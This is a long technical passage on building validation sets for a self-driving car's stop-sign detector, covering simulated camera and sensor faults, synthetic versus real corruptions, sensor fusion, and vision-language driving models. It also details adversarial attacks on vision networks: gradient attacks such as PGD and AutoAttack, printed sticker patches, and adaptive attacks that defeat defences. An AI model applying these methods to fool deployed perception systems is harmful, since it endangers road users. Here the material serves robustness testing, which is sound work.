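Other image processors would give different results. Some detect dead cells and fill them in, so the network might receive an almost perfect sign. Others sharpen the picture, which could make the line stand out more. Testers should therefore inject the fault into the raw sensor data and run the result through the vehicle's own image processor and preprocessing. Ceccarelli and Secci's result on dead pixels is limited for the same reason, since their detectors tolerated black dots on finished images, which are not quite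 the same as dead cells in the sensor.

Many recordings contain only finished frames. Testers can approximate the raw data by keeping one colour value per pixel in the Bayer pattern, setting the dead column to 0 and demosaicing again. The approximation is rough because the original processor has already changed the brightness and noise. For comparison, testers should put the clean frames through the same steps without the fault. Otherwise they may blame the dead column for a drop in accuracy that came from demosaicing twice.

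The column stays in the same place for all 170 frames, but the sign doesn't. By the time the car is 30 metres away, the sign is about 43 pixels wide and may have moved clear of the column. The whole sequence is therefore one test item, and its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case type | Dead column across a stop sign |
| Source | Drive 212, frames 1,040 to 1,209 |
| Failed component | Image sensor |
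| Point of injection | Raw data, before demosaicing |
| Setting | All cells in column 1,102 report 0 |
| Duration | All 170 frames |
| Later stages | Vehicle's image processor and preprocessing, with version numbers |
| Label | Box from the clean frames |
| Expected response | Right answer |
| Comparison | Same frames and processing, without the fault |

Before accepting the item, the testers check that the vehicle's frame filter lets it through.

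### Faults in software

Software faults are the easiest to reproduce accurately. For example, testers can swap an image's red and blue values to produce exactly what the network would receive if a programmer did so by mistake. Stop signs turn blue, but grey roads, white lines and silver cars hardly change, so a detector's score may drop sharply for stop signs but barely change when averaged over all objects.

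Wrong resizing can be harder to spot. Suppose the network expects a 640 × 640 pixel image, and the correct program shrinks the frame evenly and fills the rest of the square with a plain border. A faulty program might squeeze the whole 1,920 × 1,080 frame into the square. That divides the width by 3 but the height by only 1.7, so a 16 × 16 pixel sign ends up about 5 pixels wide and 9 high. A subtler fault is to shrink the image by keeping every second pixel when the training software averaged pairs of pixels. The frame looks normal, but thin lines and lettering come out differently.

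Simulating timing faults requires a sequence of frames. In the toolkit from Possenti and colleagues, a camera that fails silently repeats its last good frame until the fault burst ends. Another fault delivers frames 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames late, depending on severity. Their example recordings have 10 frames a second, so the delay is between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels between 1.4 and 11 metres. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, the car would travel only 0.5 to 3.7 metres at the same settings. It's safer to specify delays in milliseconds, so that they don't change with the frame rate.

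The label for a delayed frame has to match the scene at the moment the frame arrives. If testers delay the label along with the image, a detector that puts the sign where it was half a second ago will be scored as correct. If the software matches images to labels by counting frames, a single lost frame shifts every later label by one, so testers should match them by time.

To create truncated-file cases, testers should cut the compressed image file short. Painting the lower half of a frame black doesn't show how the decoding program handles missing data. Some programs report an error when a file ends early. Others return a picture with the missing part in grey, and a program that reuses its memory might leave the bottom of the previous frame in place. These outcomes require different responses.

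### Four ways to produce a fault

Most other faults force testers to choose between cost and realism.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Clean copy of the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording faults in use | High, especially for rare faults | Real fault and real scene | Rarely |
| Damaging or dirtying real equipment | Moderate to high | Real fault, often in a limited setting | Sometimes |
| Simulating the camera and its surroundings | High at first, then low | Depends on the simulator | Yes |
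| Editing recorded images | Low | Real scene, artificial fault | Yes |

A recording of a real fault is the most convincing evidence, but it is difficult to find a matching recording without the fault to compare it with. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, points out that nobody can capture the same image through both a dirty lens and a clean one in real driving. If a detector misses a car in the dirty image, testers can't tell whether it would have found the car with a clean lens.

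Testers who work on the equipment itself can choose when the fault happens. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) reports that researchers have dripped water onto a stereo camera's lens to imitate rain, but that opaque dirt would be difficult to handle this way. *Rainy screens* (2020) describes how to collect rainy images indoors from existing pictures. The method can't reproduce heavy snow or hail that changes the scene itself, but the paper suggests using a rolling clear film to collect real mud. Nascimento and colleagues recount that engineers have long injected faults into electronics through a chip's pins or by exposing chips to radiation.

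Simulators let testers control a fault exactly. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* generates cracks from the force of an impact and the strength of the glass, and motion blur from the car's speed and the exposure time. Testers can compare these settings with a real camera more easily than a label like "severe". The dust settings in *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) are less informative. The paper models each grain as a soft dark spot and uses enough grains to darken the image noticeably, which shows the effect of noticeable dust but not how much dust a lens collects in a month.

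The simplest way to edit a good frame is to lay a picture of a scratch or a raindrop over it. A more elaborate method uses a generative network, trained on examples to produce new images. According to the survey, a group at the car-parts maker Valeo added dirt this way. One network generates a dirty version of the frame, a second finds the outline of the dirt, and a program then blends only that area into the original. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) used generated dirt to train software that decides when a camera needs cleaning.

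*LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (2026) shows how easy editing has become. The researchers took 796 photographs with a small robot on an indoor-style test track, had a language model write about 10,000 descriptions of faults, and used an image generator to apply them. This produced 350,751 images, about 440 per photograph, but the set still contains only 796 views of one robot's surroundings. An image generator can also redraw parts of the scene that should stay the same, such as the position of a lane marking, which makes the original label wrong. Someone has to check for this, which offsets some of the effort saved.

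Testers can also bypass the camera and the network. Nascimento and colleagues altered the list of nearby objects that the perception software passes to the driving software, and ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights. Missed vehicles, blind areas, imaginary vehicles, late information and errors in direction all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A gradual error in distance reduced the gap between vehicles but didn't significantly raise those odds. This method can't show whether a cracked lens causes a missed vehicle, but testers can use it to decide which kinds of mistake to look for when they test a cracked lens.

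### Whether synthetic faults predict real ones

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares how a range of models that label every pixel of a street scene perform on clear images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption added and on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. If the artificial images are a good substitute for the real ones, models that do well on one set should do well on the other. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.759 over all conditions, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none.

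Correlations for single conditions varied widely. Artificial snow had a correlation of 0.867 with real snow, although the two look different to a person. The correlation was only 0.349 between artificial and real fog, and 0.270 between changes in brightness and real darkness. Artificial frost correlated more strongly with real fog (0.680) than artificial fog did, so testers can't assume that a corruption predicts the condition it is named after.

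Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers no longer need to photograph bad weather. That may be reasonable for comparing models, but safety testers usually have one model and need to know whether it meets a required score. A correlation of 0.759 means that the artificial scores account for about 58% of the variation in the real ones. Even a perfect correlation would not be enough, because if every model lost 10 points in artificial fog and 30 in real fog, the correlation could be perfect and the artificial test would still pass models that fail on the road.

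*Worsening Perception* (2021) gives the amount of artificial water in an image a physical meaning by matching its effect to that of real droplets. The researchers put water droplets on a camera lens and measured how much worse an object detector performed. They then gradually added artificial droplets to clean images to find the amount that caused the same loss. The lightest real droplets had almost no effect. The detector scored about 8 percentage points lower in a simulated world than on real images, which the researchers attributed partly to its being trained only on real images. The match was made with a single detector, and a different one may be more sensitive to real droplets than to artificial ones, so testers should set the amount with one detector and check it with another.

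*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) pairs real KITTI frames with synthetic copies that have the same camera position, and runs three fixed driving models on both. Because the pairs match, a difference in a model's output between the two must come from how the simulator renders the scene.

None of this work covers cracked lenses, failing sensors or faulty image processors. Possenti and colleagues note that public datasets of difficult conditions are mostly about weather, so testers have few recordings of broken hardware to compare with artificial faults. A laboratory could start by mounting a damaged camera beside an intact one of the same model and recording the same drive with both. It could then add an artificial fault to the intact camera's footage and adjust it until detectors lose about as much accuracy as they do on the damaged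 camera's footage. Until someone does this for a given fault, passing a test on the artificial version is weak evidence that a system can handle the real one. A failure is more useful because it shows developers a weakness they can investigate.

### Cars with several sensors

Many vehicles combine cameras with lidar, which can help when one of them fails. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found that clean lidar data made up for a partly covered camera in a detector that merges data from both sensors into a view from above. But a combined detector can also come to depend on having both. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that typical combined detectors get substantially worse when either sensor's data is missing or corrupted, and adds a component to handle such cases.

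*MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its detector kept 85.2% of its normal mean average precision without any cameras and 67.3% without lidar. The researchers say the system remains functional and preserves "essential safety margins", which seems generous given that it lost about a third of its precision without lidar. They had also removed a sensor at random during training, with a probability of 15%, so the test repeated a fault that was already in the training data. Developers can make smaller improvements to a detector that is already in use. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, added a module that improved results by 1.2% when cameras dropped out and by 4.4% in low light.

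A missing sensor is easy to detect. Possenti and colleagues argue that a second sensor gives less protection against software and calibration faults. If a camera repeats an old frame, or a knock turns the lidar by two degrees, both sensors still deliver normal-looking data, but the object positions they report don't match. At 50 metres, a two-degree error shifts an object's measured position sideways by about 1.7 metres. These faults deserve more room in a safety validation set than they get in the studies above, which mostly cover or remove a sensor.

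### Driving models that use language

Some newer driving models can answer questions about a scene or explain what they are about to do. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested one of them, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 recorded scenes with added noise, fog and changes in brightness. The model comes from Nvidia, where both researchers work. It predicts the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points and gives a reason in words. The predicted points were on average 2.00 metres from the true path with clean images and 2.30 metres with the heaviest noise.

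Some individual scenes changed much more than that small average loss suggests. With the heaviest noise, the explanation changed in 52.7% of scenes. Over all the tests, the path moved by 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it didn't. These distances combine all 64 points into a single number. Dividing by √64 gives a typical shift per point of about 2.7 metres with a changed explanation and 0.5 metres without. The researchers suggest using changes in the explanation as a warning sign. This may suit a validation set better than a car on the road, because testers have a clean copy of a foggy image to compare with and the car doesn't. The study did not include lost frames or dead cameras.

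*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen et al., 2026) tested five models on questions about driving scenes with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and blurred patches on the lens. On questions about objects in the scene, glare reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%. Its confidence did not fall to match, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points. On questions from French driving-theory tests, the model's accuracy never fell by more than 2 points.

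A model's score may stay stable on damaged images because the model handles them well or because it never relied on the images much. DriveFusionQA-4B got slightly more answers right with every kind of image damage, which is hard to attribute to better vision. Mammen and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark, DriveBench, found that such models rely heavily on the wording of the question when the image is poor. They think the models in their own tests still made some use of the damaged images, however. Testers can check by asking the same questions with a black image. If the score hardly changes, the questions are unsuitable for testing camera faults.

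Comparing a model only with itself can also make a bad model look robust. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) expresses a model's collision rate under sensor faults as a percentage of its rate with clean data. OpenEMMA already collided so often with clean data that the faults could hardly make it worse, so it appeared unaffected, with a score below 100%.

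## Building adversarial cases

Testers need a model to attack when they build adversarial cases, because an attacker looks for the change that does most harm to one particular network. An upstream failure such as a cracked lens, by contrast, damages a picture in the same way whichever network receives it. Testers also have to decide what to do with the adversarial cases when the developers replace the model.

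### An attack as a search

Let x be an image, y its correct label and L the loss, the same measure of error that developers use in training. An attacker adds a change d to the image and tries to solve

maximise L(x + d, y), with the size of d at most ε.

The size of d usually means the largest change to any single pixel value. If ε is 4/255, each value on the 0 to 255 scale may change by at most 4.

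The attacker can use many of the same methods as training. Training uses the gradient, which describes how the loss would change with each parameter. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed, calculates the gradient for each pixel value, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step:

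d = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x).

If slightly increasing a pixel value would raise the loss, the attack adds ε to it. Otherwise, it subtracts ε. Every pixel value changes by the full ε, however little it affects the loss, because the limit applies to each value separately.

A single step works best if the gradient stays the same across the whole change. It usually doesn't, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

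xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(gradient at xₜ)),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls any pixel value that has moved too far back to the limit. In one of their tests, ε was 8 and α was 2 on the 0–255 scale. Seven steps can move a value by 14, and the projection brings it back to 8.

PGD can get stuck at a local peak, where every small adjustment lowers the loss even though a larger change would raise it. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. This suggests that PGD seldom misses a much better attack of its own type, but it doesn't rule one out.

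The loss used to attack a stop-sign detector has to match the attacker's aim. To hide a sign, testers could search for the change that most lowers the confidence of every box overlapping it. To make the detector report a sign that isn't there, they could raise the confidence of a box at a chosen spot on a wall.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model (a weighted sum) to explain why these attacks work. Changing each input by at most ε can move the model's score by ε × the average size of a weight × the number of inputs.

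An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 inputs. Suppose the average weight is 0.01 and each input changes by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The score then moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the image shows a stop sign, a model that assigned this a 95% probability now assigns it 5%. If all the weights are the same size, random changes of the same strength would typically move the score by about 0.015.

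Goodfellow and colleagues tried the one-step attack on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. With ε at 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. An ε of 0.25 is a large change to the pixels, but the images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.

One proposed explanation for neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks is that they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that divide their possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the explanation were right, an image and its attacked version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, so linearity does not fully explain why networks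 fail.

### Small digital changes

An attacker who controls the data link or the preprocessing software can choose every pixel value. Mądry and colleagues tested this kind of attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They used adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked versions of the training images that are regenerated throughout training.

The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. A tester who used only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by at least 10 percentage points.

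### Printed patches and objects

An attacker who puts a printed pattern on a stop sign can't set individual pixel values in a car's camera, and the pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. The attacker can search for such a pattern by maximising the model's average loss over many views of the sign, while limiting the area the pattern covers instead of the change to each pixel.

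Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They designed the stickers to make a particular network classify the sign as a different one. The network did so in all of their laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of the frames they took from a moving car. The network only had to classify the sign, but the detector in a car also has to find it in the frame.

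A patch designed for one network may fail on another. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) discusses a printed patch that someone can wear on a hat to defeat face recognition. The patch was much less effective when its designers tried it on other recognition models.

Filming new patches for every candidate model would be slow. Testers could instead design a patch for each model using recorded frames, add it to the sign in those frames with software, and print only a few patches to check that the results hold on a real road.

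### Natural images that models get wrong

Testers can also collect unaltered photographs that a model already gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built ImageNet-A this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They gathered photographs of objects from 200 of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and removed those that a network called ResNet-50 classified correctly. They kept 7,500. A different network, DenseNet-121, got only about 2% of these right, so the two networks shared many weaknesses.

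The error rate on such a collection does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the collection excludes easy images. It is also biased against the model used to select the images, which scores zero because the collection contains only images it got wrong.

Later networks did far better on ImageNet-A. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, scored 77.1% in 2021. To find CLIP's worst cases, testers would have to repeat the selection with CLIP in place of ResNet-50. For the stop-sign detector, they could run a candidate on recordings the developers have never had and keep the frames in which it misses a sign that people can see.

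### Failures found in a simulator

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for a sequence of small image changes that would steer an aircraft off a taxiway. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to control a system's surroundings and look for the most likely way to make it fail.

The researchers used a flight simulator to model a Cessna 208B moving at 5 metres a second, with a wing camera that took one picture a second. Software shrank each picture to 8 × 16 grey pixels, which a small network turned into a rudder command. They first ran 400 ordinary simulations with random starting positions. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline.

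They then let the search program change each of the 128 pixel values by up to δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because choosing 128 values at every step would have made the search far too large, they used a verification tool called Marabou to compute which pattern of changes would push the rudder command furthest in each direction. The search program then only had to choose the direction and, in some runs, the strength. Its scoring favoured small changes, which the researchers assumed to be more likely, and heavily penalised runs in which the aircraft stayed within 10 metres of the centreline.

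With one strength available in each direction, the program found no failure when δ was 0.027. At 0.028, or about 7 levels on the 0–255 scale, it drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps, and at 0.04 it did so in 11. At 0.035, pushing constantly in one direction was not enough, so the program turned the aircraft right before swinging it sharply left. The researchers also tried random patterns in place of Marabou's, testing 5,000 at a time and using the most effective. At 0.035, these never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centreline.

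The network was easiest to fool where the aircraft crossed the centreline between two painted dashes. In repeat attacks from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway only if it crossed at a gap.

This weakness is more useful for a validation set than the altered pictures, because testers can start any controller near a gap between dashes and run the search again. Replaying the pictures to a new controller wouldn't work, because it would steer differently and its camera would soon be somewhere else. Julian and colleagues also changed the 8 × 16 images after preprocessing, and did not show that a real skid mark or puddle could have the same effect.

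### How a file of attacks goes stale

Suppose testers attack the first version of a model, save the altered images and use them to judge the second version. Mądry and colleagues ran tests that show what can go wrong. All the scores below belong to their adversarially trained network, but the attacked images come from different models:

| Model used to create the images | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
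| None (clean images) | None | 87.3% |
| Same design after ordinary training | PGD, 7 steps | 86.0% |
| Separately trained copy of the network | PGD, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| The network itself | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| The network itself | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

If the first version had ordinary training and the second had adversarial training, the saved images would lower the second version's accuracy by only 1.3 points, while a fresh 20-step attack lowers it by 41.5 points. The second version is better, since it resists the images made for the first, but testing it only on the saved images would greatly overstate its resistance to an attacker who has studied it.

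Developers who obtain such a file can also train on it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model always draws from the same pool of inputs, so defenders can collect samples and learn to handle them. An attack that depends on the model's parameters produces different images whenever those parameters change.

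Old images can be harder than new ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network against the one-step attack, its error rate was 19.6% on images made for an older network and 17.9% on images made for itself. But they made the new images with the same one-step attack they had used in training, and Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way can learn to handle that attack and still have no resistance to PGD. Comparing old and new images is therefore useful only if the new attack is strong.

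### Storing a procedure

The alternative is to store the clean images with instructions for attacking them, and to run the attack again on each candidate. For the stop-sign detector, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Attacker controls the data link and knows the network |
| Aim | No box on a visible stop sign |
| Source | Clean frames that the developers have never had |
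| Allowed change | Up to 4 levels in each pixel value |
| Attack code | PGD and a gradient-free attack, with version numbers |
| Budget | 100 steps from each of 5 starting points, then 5,000 queries |
| Seeds | Listed for every frame and starting point |
| Later stages | Candidate's own preprocessing and monitor |
| Adaptation | Changes to the attack for this candidate, with reasons |

The budget matters because a candidate tested with 10 steps will usually look better than one tested with 100.

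Testers need the network's parameters to calculate gradients. Developers may be reluctant to share them, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a test should assume the attacker knows how a defence works. They compare this to cryptography, where a system must remain secure even if everything except the key is public. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less, but the reverse doesn't hold.

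Saved attack images are still useful. They take little compute to run, and a failure on them can reveal that an update has brought back an old weakness, although a pass is not informative. A photograph of a real sticker also records details of print and light that software may get wrong.

### AutoAttack

With PGD, the tester chooses the step size, number of steps and loss, and a bad choice can make a weak model look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many of PGD's failures on fixed step sizes and on the usual loss, cross-entropy.

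The gradient of cross-entropy can vanish. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 5, 0 and −5, so the top class has a probability of 99.3%. If a developer multiplies every score by 30, the network makes the same decisions, but the probability left for the other classes is about 10⁻⁶⁵. A program using 32-bit numbers rounds that to zero. The gradient is then also zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

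Croce and Hein's alternative divides the correct class's lead over the runner-up by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, this ratio is 5/10 before the multiplication and 150/300 after it, so the scale no longer matters. They also wrote a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts at 2ε, and if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

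Across 43 models, the most successful setting of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.84%. The new PGD reduced it to 54.00% with cross-entropy and to 48.53% with the new loss.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- the new PGD with cross-entropy
- the new PGD with the new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, also aimed at nine classes
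- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes

The model succeeds on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they found lower accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

AutoAttack is still widely used. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that people regard it as the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of models that resist attacks. But AutoAttack is a test for classifiers, so testers of a stop-sign detector would have to supply their own loss and rewrite parts of the attack. The targeted version of its new loss also needs the four highest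 class scores, so it doesn't work on models with fewer than four classes.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues explain that standard attacks are not enough because people designed and tuned them against existing defences, and the attacks may fail on a new defence for reasons a determined attacker could get round.

Suppose a carmaker adds a preprocessing step that rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A very slight change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the gradient through this step is zero and PGD fails. A tester can get around this by ignoring the rounding when calculating the attack direction but keeping it when checking the result. If pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 4 levels pushes about a quarter of them over a rounding boundary, and each of those jumps by 16 levels. The average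 change that reaches the network is still 4 levels, so the rounding gives little protection.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them with adapted attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that designing such attacks can't be automated. This limits how much a stored procedure can do without people. Each time the developers change the preprocessing, the monitor or the network design, a tester has to look for new reasons why the attack might fail.

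*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) likens a final adapted attack to a final evaluation on test data. If the developers change the defence in response, someone has to design an attack on the new version. Testers can compare candidates by running the standard attack on every one, and save the adapted attack for the one the developers want to release. They can also keep some types of attack secret from the developers.

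### Signs of a weak attack

A model may score well because it is robust or because the attack was poor. Several checks can expose a poor attack:

- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step.
- An attack with full knowledge of the model should beat one without it.
- Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that don't.
- Raising ε should raise the success rate.
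- With no limit on the change, the attack should always succeed.

*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) applied such checks to one model and reported that the model passed. Gilmer and colleagues call a failed check of this kind "hardness inversion", where a model seems to do better against a stronger attacker. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so the likely cause is a search that got stuck.

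Mądry and colleagues give the example of an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with ε at 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a plain grey rectangle, on which no model can do better than guess. The reported score therefore shows that the attack was weak.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) automated part of this work with six indicators that detect problems in the search itself. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models and suggested a fix for each type of failure. An attack that passes every check may still not be the strongest available, so the model's accuracy under that attack is an upper limit on how well it resists attack.

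### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares models from RobustBench on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with changes of up to 4/255. These are four of them:

| Design | Clean images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B (2022) | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| XCiT-S12 (2022) | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 (2024) | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
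| ConvNeXt-S with convolutional stem (2023) | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |

The choice of attack can change which model looks better. Wide ResNet beats XCiT-S12 under PGD but loses to it under AutoAttack.

Robustness scores on small images depend heavily on ε, the size of the allowed change, so a score means little without it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* tested a network trained against PGD on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 23.78% to 4.13% across four values of ε. The accuracy of a network trained with a method that needs less computation fell from 22.68% to zero.

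Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the ten most robust models in each category of a ranking are 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on these images than the median model without such protection. The gap has narrowed over time.

If an attacker could choose every pixel, probably no current model would pass a test that required the stop-sign detector to be right in every adversarial case. Testers can leave these digital attacks out of the pass mark if signed camera frames already prevent them.

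### Whether tiny changes belong in the set

Gilmer and colleagues accept that people will attack machine-learning systems but doubt that they will limit themselves to tiny changes. They sort attackers by what they are free to do, and look for a realistic example of each:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody could notice | None that they found compelling |
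| A given input with its content preserved | Altering a pirated boxing broadcast to avoid detection |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advert |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam in the form of an image |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The limit on pixel changes is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it can change many pixel values by a large amount.

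Gilmer and colleagues' main example is the stop sign. Someone who wants cars to miss it can knock it over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some are missing from junctions that should have them, so self-driving cars have to cope with these failures anyway. Gilmer and colleagues therefore question the value of a detector that resists invisible changes but misses a larger number of ordinary signs.

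Raff and colleagues quantify this trade-off. Their model assumes that attacks always fool an ordinary network, while a robust one is equally accurate with or without them. If the ordinary network is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors do equal harm, the robust network is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, a loss of less than one point. The smallest loss in *VanillaBench* is 4.6 points, which would be justified only if attacks made up at least about 4.8% of inputs. If a successful attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, one attack in about 2,000 inputs would justify that loss. The model overstates the value of robust networks because it leaves out the extra cost of training them and the accuracy they lose under attack, which is large in practice.

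Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight reported attacks and argued that better system design could have reduced the risk in most of them. They still recommend robust models for some organisations, including governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also see a case for robust models where customers receive the model itself, because an attacker can take a copy apart. This arguably applies to a car's detector, since anyone can buy the car.

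Carlini and colleagues, who include Gilmer's co-author Ian Goodfellow, agree that tests with tiny input changes don't match real threats well. They admit in a footnote that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. But they give other reasons for running the tests. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker's search might find it quickly. If a determined search finds nothing, that is strong evidence that chance won't produce a failure either.

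They also argue that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. This is convincing if the attacker is on the data link and can make both tiny and large changes, but less so if the attacker is using a sticker and can't make a faint change to every pixel.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer, 2019) argues that failures under attack and failures under random noise have the same underlying cause, and recommends testing defences on noisy images as well. If that is right, an attack that no criminal would use may still point to a weakness that a noisy sensor could expose. Raff and colleagues also value research on attacks for what it shows about how models learn. Gilmer and colleagues ended their 2018 critique by saying that errors an attacker finds are still errors and are worth removing if possible,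 in a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019).

The two sides would still build different datasets. Testers following Gilmer and colleagues would include road signs covered by bags, signs lying on the ground, large stickers, and pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs. Some of these cases require testing the whole car, because no detector can find a sign lying face down in the grass. Raff and colleagues would start with a risk assessment and include only attacks that someone has a reason to carry out and that have no easier alternative. Carlini and colleagues would include a search for adversarial inputs that uses full knowledge of the model, keeps changes to the input within a stated limit, and is adapted to any defence the model has.

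A car's validation set can include all of these, but their results should count differently. A detector that misses a stop sign with a few stickers on it has failed a case that could occur on any street, so the testers have good reason to reject it. If it fails only when someone alters every pixel by 4 levels, whether to reject it depends on whether anyone could gain access to the pixels.

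## How many cases are needed and how to score them

Each condition that testers add multiplies the number of possible test cases, so nobody can run them all. Testers have to decide which combinations to cover, how many examples of each they need, and how to turn thousands of results into a judgement about the model.

### How combinations multiply

The six operational conditions in the stop-sign detector's requirements have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues adds 41 camera faults. At four severities each, these make 164 fault settings. Pairing each setting with every combination of conditions gives 283,392 cases, each with a single fault.

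Testers can rule out combinations that can't occur. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes free software that lets them exclude cases such as a sunny night. But as factors are added, the number of combinations usually grows faster than exclusions can reduce it. Forty factors with only two values each produce 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, before any exclusions.

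Pairwise coverage needs fewer cases, because it only requires every pair of values from two different factors to appear together in at least one case. For example, at least one image must combine heavy rain with dense fog, and at least one must combine it with darkness, but no image has to contain all three. The detector's six conditions have 183 such pairs. Each image contains 15 of them, and about 20 well-chosen images can cover them all.

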